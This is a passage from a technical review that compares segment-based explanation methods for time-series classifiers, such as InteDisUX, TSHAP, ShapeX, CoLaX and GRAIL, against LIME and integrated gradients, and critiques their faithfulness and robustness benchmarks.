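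High stability in these tests also doesn't imply good local fidelity. Both OptiLIME and SEGAL choose their weights by maximising the same index that the results report, without penalising a surrogate that fits badly. Meng acknowledges that stable explanations can still be useless, and compares explanations of MNIST digits by eye as a check. SEGAL marks pixels on or near the pen strokes, while the other methods also mark parts of the empty background. SEGAL's explanations look better, but its generator fills the background with blank pixels, so removing a background pixel changes almost nothing and its score has to be small. The other methods insert average values, which can leave grey specks in the background that may well affect the classifier's output.

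SEGAL's trained generator always fills in the same values for a given mask. If it filled ten segments instead of more than a thousand single readings, the method could run all 1,024 masks and return identical scores every time. How well those scores described the classifier would still depend on how closely a sum of ten separate effects could match the classifier's output.

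## Scoring segments without LIME's regression

LIME needs its distance weights and ridge penalty only because it fits a surrogate model. Other methods keep the segments but score them with the classifier's gradients or Shapley values, and some train a second model to find the patterns to score. These methods still depend on a baseline or replacement values, and a few add assumptions that LIME doesn't make.

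### InteDisUX: adding up gradients

InteDisUX, the method by Tran and colleagues, cuts the series into equal segments and gives each one the sum of its readings' integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{SIG}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} r_i.$$

Summing integrated gradients within each segment uses no random masks, so the same network and baseline give the same scores in every run. These scores keep the completeness of integrated gradients, and merging two segments only requires adding their scores.

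As with other segment scores, opposing effects within a segment cancel. If the readings in one half of a segment contribute +0.4 in total and those in the other half contribute −0.4, the segment's score is zero. Smaller initial segments make this less likely, but InteDisUX only merges segments, so it can't recover evidence that has cancelled within an initial segment.

Tran and colleagues argue that their axioms prevent useful segments from scoring zero. However, the proposition behind this claim covers only a series that differs from the baseline in that one segment. In a real heartbeat, every segment differs from a flat baseline, and a segment can then score zero without containing any opposing readings. Suppose two segments have strengths $a$ and $b$, which go from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the real series, and the classifier's output is

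$$f = 0.45 - 0.4a + 0.8ab.$$

Removing the first segment lowers the output from 0.85 to 0.45. But the gradient with respect to $a$, $0.8b - 0.4$, rises from −0.4 to +0.4 along the path and averages zero, so the first segment scores zero and the second gets the whole 0.40. The first segment's Shapley value is also zero, because adding it lowers the output by 0.4 without the second segment and raises it by 0.4 with the second segment.

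### Merging neighbours

Once it has the initial scores, InteDisUX tries every merge of two neighbouring segments. Ten segments allow nine merges. It computes two numbers for each:

- The discrimination gain is the increase in the average distance between neighbouring segments. It is meant to keep similar readings together and put boundaries where the series changes.
- The faithfulness gain is the change in the faithfulness score, which is how far the true class's probability falls when the top segment is reversed. The top segment is the one with the largest score, ignoring its sign.

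The method discards any merge for which either gain is negative and carries out the remaining merge with the largest discrimination gain. It repeats this with the new segments until no acceptable merge is left.

The faithfulness condition is weaker than it sounds, because it depends only on the top segment. Merging two unimportant segments at the start of a heartbeat leaves the top segment as it was, so the gain is zero and the merge passes. The discrimination gain then makes the decision, and it doesn't always favour similar neighbours. Tran and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, which finds the nearest match in the other segment for every reading and takes the worst of these distances:

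$$d(A, B) = \max\Big\{ \max_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} |a - b|,\; \max_{b \in B} \min_{a \in A} |a - b| \Big\}.$$

Suppose three flat segments have heights of 0, 0 and 2, and the distance compares only heights. The distances between neighbours are 0 and 2, which average 1. Merging the two segments at 0 is sensible and leaves two segments that are 2 apart, a gain of 1. Merging the second and third is a bad choice but gives the same gain, because the merged segment still contains a reading at 2.

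This procedure lets the number of segments vary from one series to the next. The number varied on Chinatown, where pedestrian counts depend on the day's events, but was almost constant on HandOutlines.

### Twelve datasets and five networks

Tran and colleagues compared InteDisUX with LIMESegment, LEFTIST and Neves and colleagues' method on 12 UCR datasets. The scores below are averages over five types of network, including a convolutional network and a Transformer.

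| Dataset | Faithfulness: LIMESegment | Faithfulness: InteDisUX | Robustness: LIMESegment | Robustness: InteDisUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.348 | 0.578 | 0.493 | 0.550 |
| Strawberry | 0.364 | 0.738 | 0.863 | 0.514 |
| GunPoint (age) | 0.013 | 0.249 | 0.879 | 0.984 |
| HandOutlines | 0.325 | 0.557 | 0.597 | 0.757 |
| Yoga | 0.292 | 0.427 | 0.317 | 0.456 |
| ECG200 | 0.179 | 0.666 | 0.780 | 0.622 |
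| GunPoint (gender) | 0.038 | 0.252 | 0.880 | 0.979 |
| Dodger | 0.271 | 0.425 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Chinatown | 0.333 | 0.776 | 0.833 | 0.996 |
| Freezer | 0.023 | 0.252 | 0.777 | 0.739 |
| HouseTwenty | 0.088 | 0.310 | 0.911 | 0.998 |
| Worms | 0.186 | 0.328 | 0.587 | 0.610 |

InteDisUX is more faithful than LIMESegment on all 12 datasets and more robust on eight. Faithfulness averages 0.46 for InteDisUX and 0.21 for LIMESegment. Their robustness is nearly equal, at 0.76 and 0.74, and LIMESegment is clearly more robust on Strawberry and ECG200.

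Results also varied widely between networks. On HouseTwenty, InteDisUX's faithfulness averaged 0.310 across the five networks, with a spread of 0.319, so the result for any one network could be quite different from the average.

The older LIME methods mostly did worse than LIMESegment, although the method by Neves and colleagues was more faithful on ECG200 (0.217). LEFTIST's robustness on ECG200 was 0.090. If it used its default ten segments, picking a segment at random each time would have scored about 0.10.

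### Which part of InteDisUX helps?

Tran and colleagues tested two partial versions of the method to see how much the gradients and the merging each contribute to its score. The table shows the number of datasets on which each version beat LIMESegment.

| Version | How it chooses segments | More faithful | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGSegment | LIMESegment's own cuts | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
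| DisSIGSegment | Merging by discrimination gain only | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| InteDisUX | Merging with both gains | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

SIGSegment is the most informative of the three. It scores the same segments as LIMESegment, so a longer top segment can't explain its wins, and nothing in it is tuned to the test. Its 11 wins are decent evidence that summed gradients pick a better top segment than LIMESegment's regression. They are weaker evidence about LIME in general, because LIMESegment's scores also depend on its background signal, and the same regression might have done better with a different replacement signal.

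Gradients did not make the explanations more robust, but merging did. DisSIGSegment was more robust than SIGSegment on 11 datasets and more faithful on only six. (Elsewhere in the paper, Tran and colleagues describe DisSIGSegment as the more faithful of the two, which six out of 12 doesn't support.)

The faithfulness gain then raised the faithfulness score on every dataset, as expected, since the method optimises the same measure the paper uses to evaluate it. LIMESegment was not optimised for that measure. A fairer test would choose the merges by reversing segments and then evaluate the result by replacing them, or by some other alteration not used to choose the merges.

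Using the true class is also a problem in practice, because a hospital that wants an explanation for a new patient doesn't yet know that class. The software would have to use the predicted class instead.

InteDisUX also needs the classifier's gradients, so it can't explain a commercial system that returns only a probability.

The sign of a score can also be confusing. In an example from Dodger, which separates game days from normal days, the middle of the series gets a strongly positive score on a game day and a negative one on a normal day. Tran and colleagues take the negative score to mean that low values help the network recognise a normal day. This interpretation holds only if both scores refer to the game-day class. If the negative score referred to the normal class, it would mean that the segment counted against the correct answer.

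### Shapley values with segments as units

Shapley values can be computed from the classifier's outputs alone. For the heartbeat with segments A, B and C, LIME and Shapley scoring use the same eight masked copies. Both score B as a weighted average of the rises in probability when B is added, but they weight those rises differently.

| Segments already present | Rise when B is added | LIME (equal weights) | Shapley value | TSHAP |
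|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A | 0.60 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **B's score** | | **0.5875** | **0.5833** | **0.5750** |

The Shapley weights come from the six possible orders of adding the three segments. B comes first in two of them and last in two, so each of those cases gets a third of the weight. In the other two orders, B comes second, once after A and once after C.

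With only three segments, the choice between Shapley values and LIME's weighting hardly matters. With ten, Shapley values give a tenth of the weight to each possible number of other segments present, from zero to nine. LIME with equal weights puts about half its weight on cases with four or five others present and only 0.2% on the case with all nine. LIME's usual distance weights then give more weight to copies that keep most of the series. Shapley values weight nearly empty and nearly full copies equally, so much of every score comes from series made up almost entirely of replacement values.

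*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) computes Shapley values for windows of consecutive readings. One version uses equal windows, a second slides a window along the series, and a third keeps splitting the series until it meets a stopping condition. For series of 120 hourly readings, grouping the readings in tens cut computing time by 80% compared with running Kernel SHAP on single readings.

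WindowSHAP, however, still uses a regression similar to LIME's. It estimates Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, which *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes as based on the same idea as LIME. Its scores can therefore still be unstable when a run samples too few masks.

### TSHAP: one window against the rest

Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP*, avoid the regression by considering only two units at a time, a window $w$ and everything outside it. Two units have just two possible orders, so the exact Shapley value needs four outputs:

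$$\phi(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ f(x) - f(x \text{ without } w) + f(\text{only } w) - f(\bar{x}) \big],$$

where $\bar{x}$ consists entirely of replacement values. For B, this is half of $(0.90 - 0.30) + (0.70 - 0.15)$, or 0.575. A scores 0.10 and C scores 0.05.

TSHAP's values are exact only for this two-unit game. As the zeros in the table show, TSHAP never tests B with only A or only C present, so it can miss evidence. Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 when at least two of the three segments are present and 0.10 otherwise. Removing one segment from the full series or adding one to the empty series leaves the output unchanged, so TSHAP scores all three segments zero, although their ordinary Shapley values are 0.27 each.

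TSHAP slides a window along the series and scores each reading by averaging the scores of all the windows that contain it. This avoids fixed segment boundaries but spreads credit to irrelevant neighbours. A second version, TSHAP ROI (for "regions of interest"), keeps the windows whose scores exceed a tenth of the largest score, joins those that touch, and rescores each joined region. In the resulting segment explanation, most of the series usually scores zero.

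To test this, Le Nguyen and Ifrim wrote a short program to use in place of a trained classifier. It counts the cycles in two waves and adds up the frequencies. Because they knew exactly how the program reached its answer, they could work out what a correct explanation should look like, which is impossible with a trained network. The table shows how closely each method matched that explanation.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
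|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding window | 0.486 | 0.975 | 0.646 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.851 |
| WindowSHAP, equal windows | 0.614 | 0.946 | 0.742 |
| LEFTIST | 0.325 | 0.838 | 0.467 |
| LIMESegment | 0.144 | 0.378 | 0.208 |
| Random scores | 0.191 | 0.496 | 0.275 |

LIMESegment did worse than random scores. This is a single artificial problem with 30 test series, but the program's method of classifying them was about as simple as a classifier's can be. A segment method ought to do well on a series in which both waves matter throughout and there is no signal between them.

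TSHAP's own results depended heavily on the replacement values. When those came from the training series, the cosine similarity between its scores and the correct ones (1 for the same pattern, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.906. With zeros it was −0.174. The program assigns a flat line to one class with certainty, because a line with no cycles falls below its threshold. Real classifiers can also be very confident about flat lines. Le Nguyen and Ifrim trained the ROCKET classifier on each of 49 two-class datasets and gave it a series of zeros. In 42 cases, it assigned one class a probability above 0.95. They recommend replacement values for which the classifier's output is close to 0.5, so that the values don't themselves favor one class.

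On five real UCR datasets, the differences were much smaller. The test replaced the highest-scoring tenth of each series, and separately the most negative tenth, and measured the gap between the two resulting probabilities. The gap averaged 0.213 for TSHAP with a sliding window, 0.196 for LIMESegment, 0.183 for TSHAP ROI, 0.110 for LEFTIST and 0.027 for random scores. On Wine, random scores (0.154) beat the sliding window (0.059). On ECG200, LEFTIST (0.190) beat LIMESegment (0.123), while Tran and colleagues found the opposite with their reversal test. The test also used zeros as the replacement, despite the authors' own evidence that zeros carry information about the class. I would not choose between TSHAP and LIMESegment based on these numbers.

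TSHAP is at least fast. Its two versions took seven minutes in total on the real datasets, while WindowSHAP with equal windows took more than five hours.

### When the evidence spans several channels

A segment that covers all the channels of a recording can't show which channel mattered, and scoring every channel separately can split up a pattern that several of them share. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) instead groups channels that depend on each other, using a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships. Within each group, it cuts the series wherever the distribution of the readings changes by more than chance would explain. Each unit it scores is one group of channels during one segment, and different groups can have different boundaries. The method then estimates each unit's Shapley value by adding the units in random orders.

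On PTB-XL, a set of 12-channel ECGs, the method grouped several neighbouring chest electrodes together. For a single-channel heartbeat there is nothing to group, so the method only computes Shapley values for the segments it has cut.

Kim and Park compared GroupSegment-SHAP with five other Shapley methods on two classification and two forecasting problems. On all four, prediction error grew fastest when the test removed the entries that GroupSegment-SHAP scored highest. This growth measured 0.171 on PTB-XL, against 0.132 for the next best method. The comparison included no LIME method, and both the explanations and the test replaced removed entries with the average. GroupSegment-SHAP also came first on synthetic data, but Kim and Park acknowledge that this test may have favoured it because the planted patterns had the same group-and-segment form that it searches for.

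They also took the method apart on ETTm1, a forecasting dataset from an electricity transformer. Higher scores are better.

| Channels | Cuts at distribution changes | Fixed windows, same number |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Separate | 18.15 | 20.79 |

Grouping the channels helped with both fixed windows and more elaborate segmentation. The elaborate segmentation did better than fixed windows only when the channels were grouped, and did worse when they were separate. Papadeas and colleagues similarly found that elaborate segmentation rarely improved Shapley explanations.

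### Collecting the peaks of an attribution map

All these methods score stretches that they have cut without asking where the classifier's evidence is, or in InteDisUX's case only while merging. Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, go the other way and read the segments off an attribution map. The method looks for a reading with a high score and extends a stretch from there. A stretch from $l$ to $r$ qualifies as an "implet" if

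$$\sum_{i=l}^{r} |r_i| + \lambda (r - l + 1) \ge \phi,$$

where $r_i$ is the normalised score of reading $i$. The second term rewards length, so that the method can bridge small gaps between high scores. The settings are $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\phi = 1$, and a stretch must contain at least three readings and at most half the series.

Summing absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, so +0.4 and −0.4 add up to 0.8 instead of 0. However, readers can no longer tell from the total whether the segment supports the class or counts against it.

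The printed rule is flawed, though, because it always picks the longest stretch allowed. The method ends each stretch where the left-hand side is largest, and every additional reading increases the left-hand side. In a heartbeat of 96 readings, any stretch that began in the first half would be 48 readings long. The software presumably applies some other penalty, since the stated aim is concise explanations.

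A second step, Coh-Implet, collects the stretches from many series and clusters those with similar shapes and scores, using dynamic time warping to compare stretches of different lengths. A user can then look at a handful of typical patterns instead of hundreds of separate explanations, which helps them check what the classifier has learned overall. Neither LIME nor InteDisUX is designed for this kind of overall check.

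However, the segment scores depend entirely on the attribution map. The paper's stated core assumption is that high attribution scores mark the time steps that influence the prediction.

### Learning the patterns first

*ShapeX* cuts each series around shapelets, or prototypes, that it learns and fixes before it explains any predictions. Training favors shapelets that help predict the class, resemble real segments of the data and differ from one another. When ShapeX scores the segments that match these shapelets, it replaces each segment it removes with a straight line.

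The main test used four synthetic datasets and a set of ECGs, all with reference regions marking the time steps that should matter. The class depends on how many copies of a pattern the series contains in the MCC datasets, and on which pattern appears in the MTC datasets. The pattern is no taller than the background in datasets labeled E, and taller in those labeled H. For a Transformer, ShapeX had an AUC-PR of 0.641 on MCC-E, compared with 0.476 for the best rival and 0.363 for integrated gradients. On the ECGs, it scored 0.723, compared with 0.660 for TimeX++, which trains a second model to imitate the classifier, and 0.418 for integrated gradients.

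One of the paper's ablations makes me doubt what the ECG result measures. That version skips the Shapley values and uses the strength of the prototype matches as the explanation. As the paper describes it, the prototypes are trained on the class labels without using the classifier's outputs, so this explanation would be the same for any classifier. It still scored 0.698, more than TimeX++. A method can therefore do very well on this test by finding where doctors would look, even if it reveals nothing about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by regions that people have marked applies fairly strongly here.

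The occlusion tests are better evidence because they involve the classifier. They removed each method's lowest-scoring readings first, and across 112 UCR datasets ShapeX preserved the classifier's performance better on average than its rivals did. On two datasets, it also did better than a version of itself with equal-length segments. These results favour choosing segment boundaries carefully more than those of Papadeas and colleagues do, perhaps because ShapeX's segments come from patterns that distinguish the classes, while most of theirs came from changes in the signal.

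The paper also claims that its scores reveal causes and not just correlations. Masking a segment and rerunning the classifier is an experiment on the classifier, but LIME runs the same kind of experiment. The scores also depend on the straight-line replacement, and they are not always full Shapley values because the method takes the shortcut of trying only connected combinations.

Learning the patterns requires extra training, and users must choose the number of prototypes, their length and the matching threshold for each dataset.

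### Letting the rest of the series change a pattern's relevance

A fast heartbeat may be normal during exercise and alarming during sleep. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, object that methods like ShapeX match a pattern in the same way whatever surrounds it. CoLaX keeps the prototypes and adds a second network that summarises the whole series. The summary adjusts the strength $A_{t,k}$ with which prototype $k$ matches at time $t$:

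$$A^{\text{ctx}}_{t,k} = w_k\, A_{t,k}\,(1 + \alpha c_t).$$

The weight $w_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how relevant the prototype is to this series. The signal $c_t$ raises the match at time steps that fit one of the learned contexts well, and $\alpha$ controls by how much. Stretches where the adjusted match exceeds a threshold become the units for Shapley scoring.

Suppose a prototype matches a stretch with a strength of 0.7, the threshold is 0.5 and $c_t$ is zero. In a series where $w_k = 0.9$, the adjusted match is 0.63 and the stretch gets a score. In a series where $w_k = 0.4$, the adjusted match is 0.28 and the stretch is left out, however much the classifier depends on it. The classifier determines the scores, but only for stretches that CoLaX's own networks select. CoLaX never masks the stretches it leaves out, so they stay in every copy.

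The table shows AUC-PR for two of the synthetic datasets and the ECGs. Zhang and colleagues took the reference regions and the competing methods from ShapeX's experiments.

| Method | MCC-E | MCC-H | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.363 | 0.436 | 0.418 |
| TimeX++ | 0.368 | 0.639 | 0.660 |
| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 | 0.723 |
| CoLaX without the context network | 0.290 | 0.902 | – |
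| CoLaX | 0.933 | 0.977 | 0.741 |

CoLaX is far ahead on the synthetic data, with an average of 0.888 over all four datasets. On the real ECGs, it leads ShapeX by only 0.018, and ShapeX did better on two other measures, one averaging precision over all thresholds and the other averaging recall.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to context. When they removed the context network and replaced the weights $w_k$ with fixed weights shared by every series, the average fell from 0.888 to 0.637. That supports their explanation, but some of the loss may come from removing a part that the rest of the system had been built around. CoLaX without its context network is close to ShapeX in design, yet it scored 0.290 on MCC-E, while ShapeX scored 0.641.

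It is also unclear how well these datasets test the exercise-and-sleep problem. Counting patterns requires looking at the whole series, but none of the four datasets is described as having resting and active states in which the same pattern means different things. A direct test would put the same pattern in both states, let it determine the class in only one, and check whether its score differs between them.

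CoLaX's explanations were stable under small changes to the series. Zhang and colleagues kept only the altered series that the classifier still labelled the same way. With added noise, the rankings of the time steps had an average correlation of 0.99 with the originals, and the highest-scoring time steps overlapped by 88%. Shifting the series by one to five steps reduced the overlap to 72%, partly because a correct explanation should move with the pattern. They ran this test only on CoLaX and did not compare it with InteDisUX on any test, so the two most elaborate alternatives to LIME's regression have not yet been compared on the same data.

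## Segment explanations and attribution maps under the same tests

Segments are meant to be easier to read than attribution maps, but most studies of segment methods don't show whether segments are also more faithful. These studies compare one segment method with another, as Tran and colleagues did with InteDisUX and three versions of LIME. Even when a study includes both kinds of explanation, a LIME explanation and a gradient map often differ in both the units they score (stretches or single readings) and the scoring method (a regression on masked copies or the classifier's gradients). If one does better, either difference could be the reason.

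### LIME without segments

LIME appeared to perform very poorly in an early comparison. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) applied five explanation methods to nine UCR datasets and a heartbeat dataset. They trained a small convolutional network and a recurrent network on each dataset, and a ResNet on some. They then altered each series where the explanation scores were highest and measured how much accuracy fell. They set the readings to zero, inverted them, reversed a short stretch or replaced it with its mean. As a control, they made the same changes at random positions.

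LIME did worse than the random control in eight of the twelve combinations of three network types and four alterations. On the ResNets, setting LIME's top readings to zero produced a drop of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for random readings and 0.29 for SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

However, LIME scored each reading separately here, not segments, and a series in FordA, one of the ten datasets, has 500 readings. Schlegel and colleagues attribute LIME's failure to this large number of units. That is probably part of the cause, but it can't be all of it, because SHAP also scored single readings and beat the random control in all twelve cases.

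In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) reported more favorable faithfulness results for LIME. They trained a convolutional network on each of six datasets and explained 100 test series per dataset, again using LIME without segments. One of their measures, infidelity, is the error in using the scores to predict how the output changes when the series is altered. Integrated gradients had lower infidelity on four datasets and LIME on two, but the difference was about 4% or less on five of the six. They also started from a series of zeros, restored the highest-scoring readings first and counted how many were needed to recover 90% of the original predictions. On ECG5000, a larger set of heartbeats than ECG200, this took 8% of the readings with LIME and 11% with integrated gradients. On FordA, it took 79% with LIME and 70% with integrated gradients.

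The clear difference was in robustness. When the series changed slightly, LIME's scores changed more than those of integrated gradients on all six datasets. On FordA, the sensitivity was 0.697 for LIME and 0.091 for integrated gradients (lower is better). Random sampling may explain much of this difference. LIME and three Shapley methods, which all estimate their scores from random samples, had sensitivities between 0.55 and 1.04 on FordA. The other eight methods were all below 0.1. They included occlusion, which also alters the series, so the alterations are unlikely to be the problem.

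*Don't Get Me Wrong* moved partway towards segments by using LIME and Kernel SHAP to score 50 short blocks. In a GunPoint series of 150 readings, each block is three readings long, still much too short to be a recognisable pattern. Kernel SHAP was fairly robust here, although it had been among the least robust methods in the tests by Mercier and colleagues. Having fewer scores to estimate may have helped, but LIME had the same blocks and the same 1,000 samples, and its robustness was still low on average. Plain gradients also had low average robustness.

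None of the nine methods in *Don't Get Me Wrong* scored best on every measure. In an example with a convolutional network on FordB, plain gradients and LIME passed the checks, while integrated gradients failed because its maps for different classes were too similar. Random maps got a fairly high faithfulness score of 0.57 there, so passing was not very difficult.

### LEFTIST against gradient maps

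In the benchmark *XTSC-Bench*, Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) tested a version of LIME that does use segments. They generated 60 single-channel and 60 multi-channel datasets, following the recipe of Ismail and colleagues. Each series has 50 time steps and a planted signal at a known position. They trained a ResNet-style convolutional network and a small LSTM on each dataset, and tested explanations only for networks that were more than 90% accurate.

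They compared eleven explainers:

- Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a gradient-based Shapley method, each with and without temporal saliency rescaling.
- Occlusion, also with and without rescaling.
- LEFTIST, which replaced segments with pieces of other series and could explain only the single-channel data.
- Two methods that produce a similar series with a different prediction instead of scoring the original.

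Höllig and colleagues tested faithfulness by overwriting sets of readings and correlating the drop in the classifier's output with the sum of those readings' scores. They drew the new values from the same random process as the original data, as in the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues. Most explainers did about equally well, and LEFTIST was the least faithful.

Höllig and colleagues attribute this to LEFTIST's surrogate model, because the other methods use either the network's gradients or frequent calls to the classifier. But LEFTIST also calls the classifier once for every masked copy. It differs from the other methods because it then approximates the classifier's outputs as a sum of separate effects.

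The test may also have put LEFTIST at a disadvantage, because it adds up scores for single readings, while LEFTIST gives every reading in a segment the same score. The smallest planted signals cover no more than two of the 50 time steps. If LEFTIST used its default ten segments, each was five steps long, so even a correct explanation would have given the same score to at least three irrelevant readings. A fairer test would also have overwritten whole segments and compared the results with both LEFTIST's scores and the gradients summed over the same segments.

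The robustness results are less clear. On single-channel data, Höllig and colleagues found that occlusion and LEFTIST, as a group, were less sensitive to small changes than the two methods that produce a new series. They suggest that gradients may vary more because they depend on the network's internals. The paper gives these results as box plots without numerical values, and its discussion doesn't separate LEFTIST from occlusion, so it doesn't establish that LEFTIST is more robust than gradient maps.

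Still, this benchmark has the advantage that none of its authors invented LEFTIST or the gradient methods. But they developed one of the two example-based methods, and their research centre maintains the version of LEFTIST they tested.

### How GRAIL removes a wave

Menadjiev and colleagues ran the same tests on segment methods and gradient methods, using the same regions, to evaluate their own method, GRAIL. GRAIL differs from LIME in both its units and its replacements.

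GRAIL starts with regions an expert could name, such as the waves of a heartbeat. It describes each region by a few features, such as its level, its slope and the height of its peak. To remove a feature, it swaps the real value for one from a reference group, by default normal heartbeats. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, then redraws the region so that it has the new features and joins up with the readings on either side. Removing the main spike therefore produces a heartbeat with a different spike, whereas LIME might leave a flat line.

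GRAIL's generator uses only a few readings at each edge of a region, so it is less likely than the one by Meng and colleagues to restore the evidence it removes. But the default reference group favours one class. If the classifier already classifies a heartbeat as normal, replacing one of its waves with another normal one will probably change very little. Menadjiev and colleagues offer other reference groups and found that the choice had little effect on measured faithfulness, with scores ranging from 0.669 to 0.696 on ECG data.

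To score the features, GRAIL uses Owen values, a two-level version of Shapley values. The average now runs only over orders that keep each region's features together:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \big[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \big].$$

The notation is the same as for Shapley values, with two exceptions. $\Pi$ is the set of permitted orders, and $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ keep their real values and the generator redraws the rest. The output is in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, so a probability of 0.90 becomes about 2.2.

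Suppose the spike has two features, height and width, and the tail has one, its level. Three features can be added in six orders. Two of these put the tail's level between the spike's height and width, so GRAIL leaves them out and averages over the other four. The Owen values of height and width then sum exactly to the Shapley value of the whole spike. A reader can start with the important region and then see which of its features mattered. Neither LIME nor a heatmap can show this second step.

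Real heartbeats have too many features to try every order, so GRAIL samples 128 orders. It also uses the same random draws before and after adding a feature, because part of the measured difference would otherwise come from having two different random curves.

GRAIL can score a patient's age and sex alongside the waves, provided the classifier uses them. In a test on 40 heartbeats with a classifier that detects left-ventricular hypertrophy, age had a larger average score than any wave and ranked first in 62.5% of cases. When only the waves were ranked, the QRS complex came first, as expected, in 57.5% of cases, but this fell to 32.5% when age and sex were included. A heatmap of the signal alone would not have shown how much the classifier relied on age.

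### LIMESegment against integrated gradients

Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with twelve other methods on six datasets, using an InceptionTime classifier for each. Synth and Mixed are synthetic, and Mixed also includes facts about each case, similar to a patient's age. ECG and LUDB contain real heartbeats on which cardiologists have marked the waves. FordA contains sensor readings from engines, and Wafer contains sensor readings from semiconductor production.

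The faithfulness test removes each region, records how the classifier responds, and computes the rank correlation between those responses and the explanation's scores. The test uses both "realistic" removal, which redraws the region with a generator, as GRAIL does, and "simple" removal, which pastes in a replacement without trying to make the series look real.

All the competing methods had to explain the same regions, so integrated gradients was represented by regional scores, and noise within a region didn't count against it. This is a fair comparison of scoring methods, but it can't show whether regions are better units than single readings. It also provides little evidence about LIMESegment's own way of dividing a series.

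The table shows the scores for the most relevant methods. The TS-MULE version is the one with equal windows.

| Dataset | Removal | LIMESegment | TS-MULE | Kernel SHAP | Integrated gradients | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | Realistic | −0.290 | −0.286 | −0.227 | −0.288 | 0.872 |
| Synth | Simple | 0.541 | 0.550 | 0.491 | 0.568 | −0.184 |
| Mixed | Realistic | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.149 | 0.526 | 0.921 |
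| Mixed | Simple | 0.363 | 0.330 | 0.385 | 0.358 | 0.219 |
| ECG | Realistic | 0.507 | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.518 | 0.828 |
| ECG | Simple | 0.304 | 0.418 | 0.478 | 0.426 | 0.374 |
| LUDB | Realistic | 0.274 | 0.407 | 0.462 | 0.317 | 0.657 |
| LUDB | Simple | 0.282 | 0.518 | 0.611 | 0.406 | 0.535 |
| FordA | Realistic | 0.093 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.077 | 0.864 |
| FordA | Simple | 0.355 | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.311 | 0.048 |
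| Wafer | Realistic | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.007 | 0.542 |
| Wafer | Simple | 0.110 | 0.045 | 0.152 | 0.081 | −0.079 |

LIMESegment and integrated gradients each score better in six of the twelve comparisons. Under both kinds of removal, integrated gradients does better on Synth, ECG and LUDB, and LIMESegment does better on Mixed, FordA and Wafer. Many of the differences are tiny, and the largest are on the two heartbeat datasets under simple removal, where integrated gradients leads by 0.12. Under realistic removal on FordA, LIMESegment's 0.093 is the best score among the twelve methods compared with GRAIL, but it is so close to zero that its lead over integrated gradients means very little.

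These results are less favourable to gradients than those of Tran and colleagues, whose summed gradients nearly always beat LIMESegment, even on LIMESegment's own segments. But the tests differ, since Tran and colleagues reversed only the top segment, while this test removes every region and takes the whole ranking into account.

LIMESegment is also not the strongest method of its family here. TS-MULE beats integrated gradients in seven of the twelve comparisons, and Kernel SHAP in nine. Kernel SHAP did far worse when Turbé and colleagues used it to score single readings. It does better here, where it scores only a few regions, which suggests that such regressions work reasonably well when they have few scores to estimate. But integrated gradients beats Kernel SHAP on Mixed with realistic removal, by 0.526 to 0.149, so neither approach is better in every comparison.

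### The removal rule changes the ranking

The removal rule affects the results far more than the choice between LIMESegment and integrated gradients. On Synth, GRAIL ranks first with realistic removal and last with simple removal. The other twelve methods all have negative scores with realistic removal and positive scores with simple removal.

Menadjiev and colleagues argue that the rival methods score well with simple removal because most of them also remove regions by pasting in replacements. This criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to GRAIL, which computes its scores by redrawing regions with a generator. The realistic test removes regions in the same way.

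The GRAIL paper argues that the disagreement disappears on real ECG data, and its summary claims that GRAIL still wins there under simple removal, the rule its rivals prefer. But in the paper's own table, eight of the twelve rivals beat GRAIL on ECG under that rule. The best of them, a version of WindowSHAP, scored 0.517, compared with GRAIL's 0.374. GRAIL keeps a respectable score on ECG and LUDB under both rules, which is better evidence for it than the synthetic results. On FordA, which is also real data, it drops from first place to last when the rule changes.

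Realistic removal also produces more realistic regions on some datasets than on others. The background in Synth is random noise in which each reading is independent of the next, while the generator draws smooth curves. Menadjiev and colleagues compared the basic statistics of the redrawn regions with those of the originals and found a distance of 2.24 on Synth and 0.36 on ECG. GRAIL's biggest advantage over other methods on the synthetic data therefore comes from a test in which the "realistic" regions look least like the real ones.

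They also tried two neural networks as generators on Synth, keeping the regions and the classifier's task the same. GRAIL's score with realistic removal fell from 0.662 with the Gaussian process to 0.610 with the first network and 0.430 with the second, although the second was so slow that they sampled far fewer orders with it. With simple removal, changing the generator raised the score from slightly negative (−0.092) to clearly positive (0.335 and 0.439).

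Another check measured whether the generator's uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, meaning that real readings fall inside its predicted ranges as often as they should. The calibration error was between 0.23 and 0.40, where zero is perfect, so the ranges were badly off even on ECG data. Menadjiev and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a good faithfulness score doesn't prove that the generator is a good model of the data.

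### Small samples and no users

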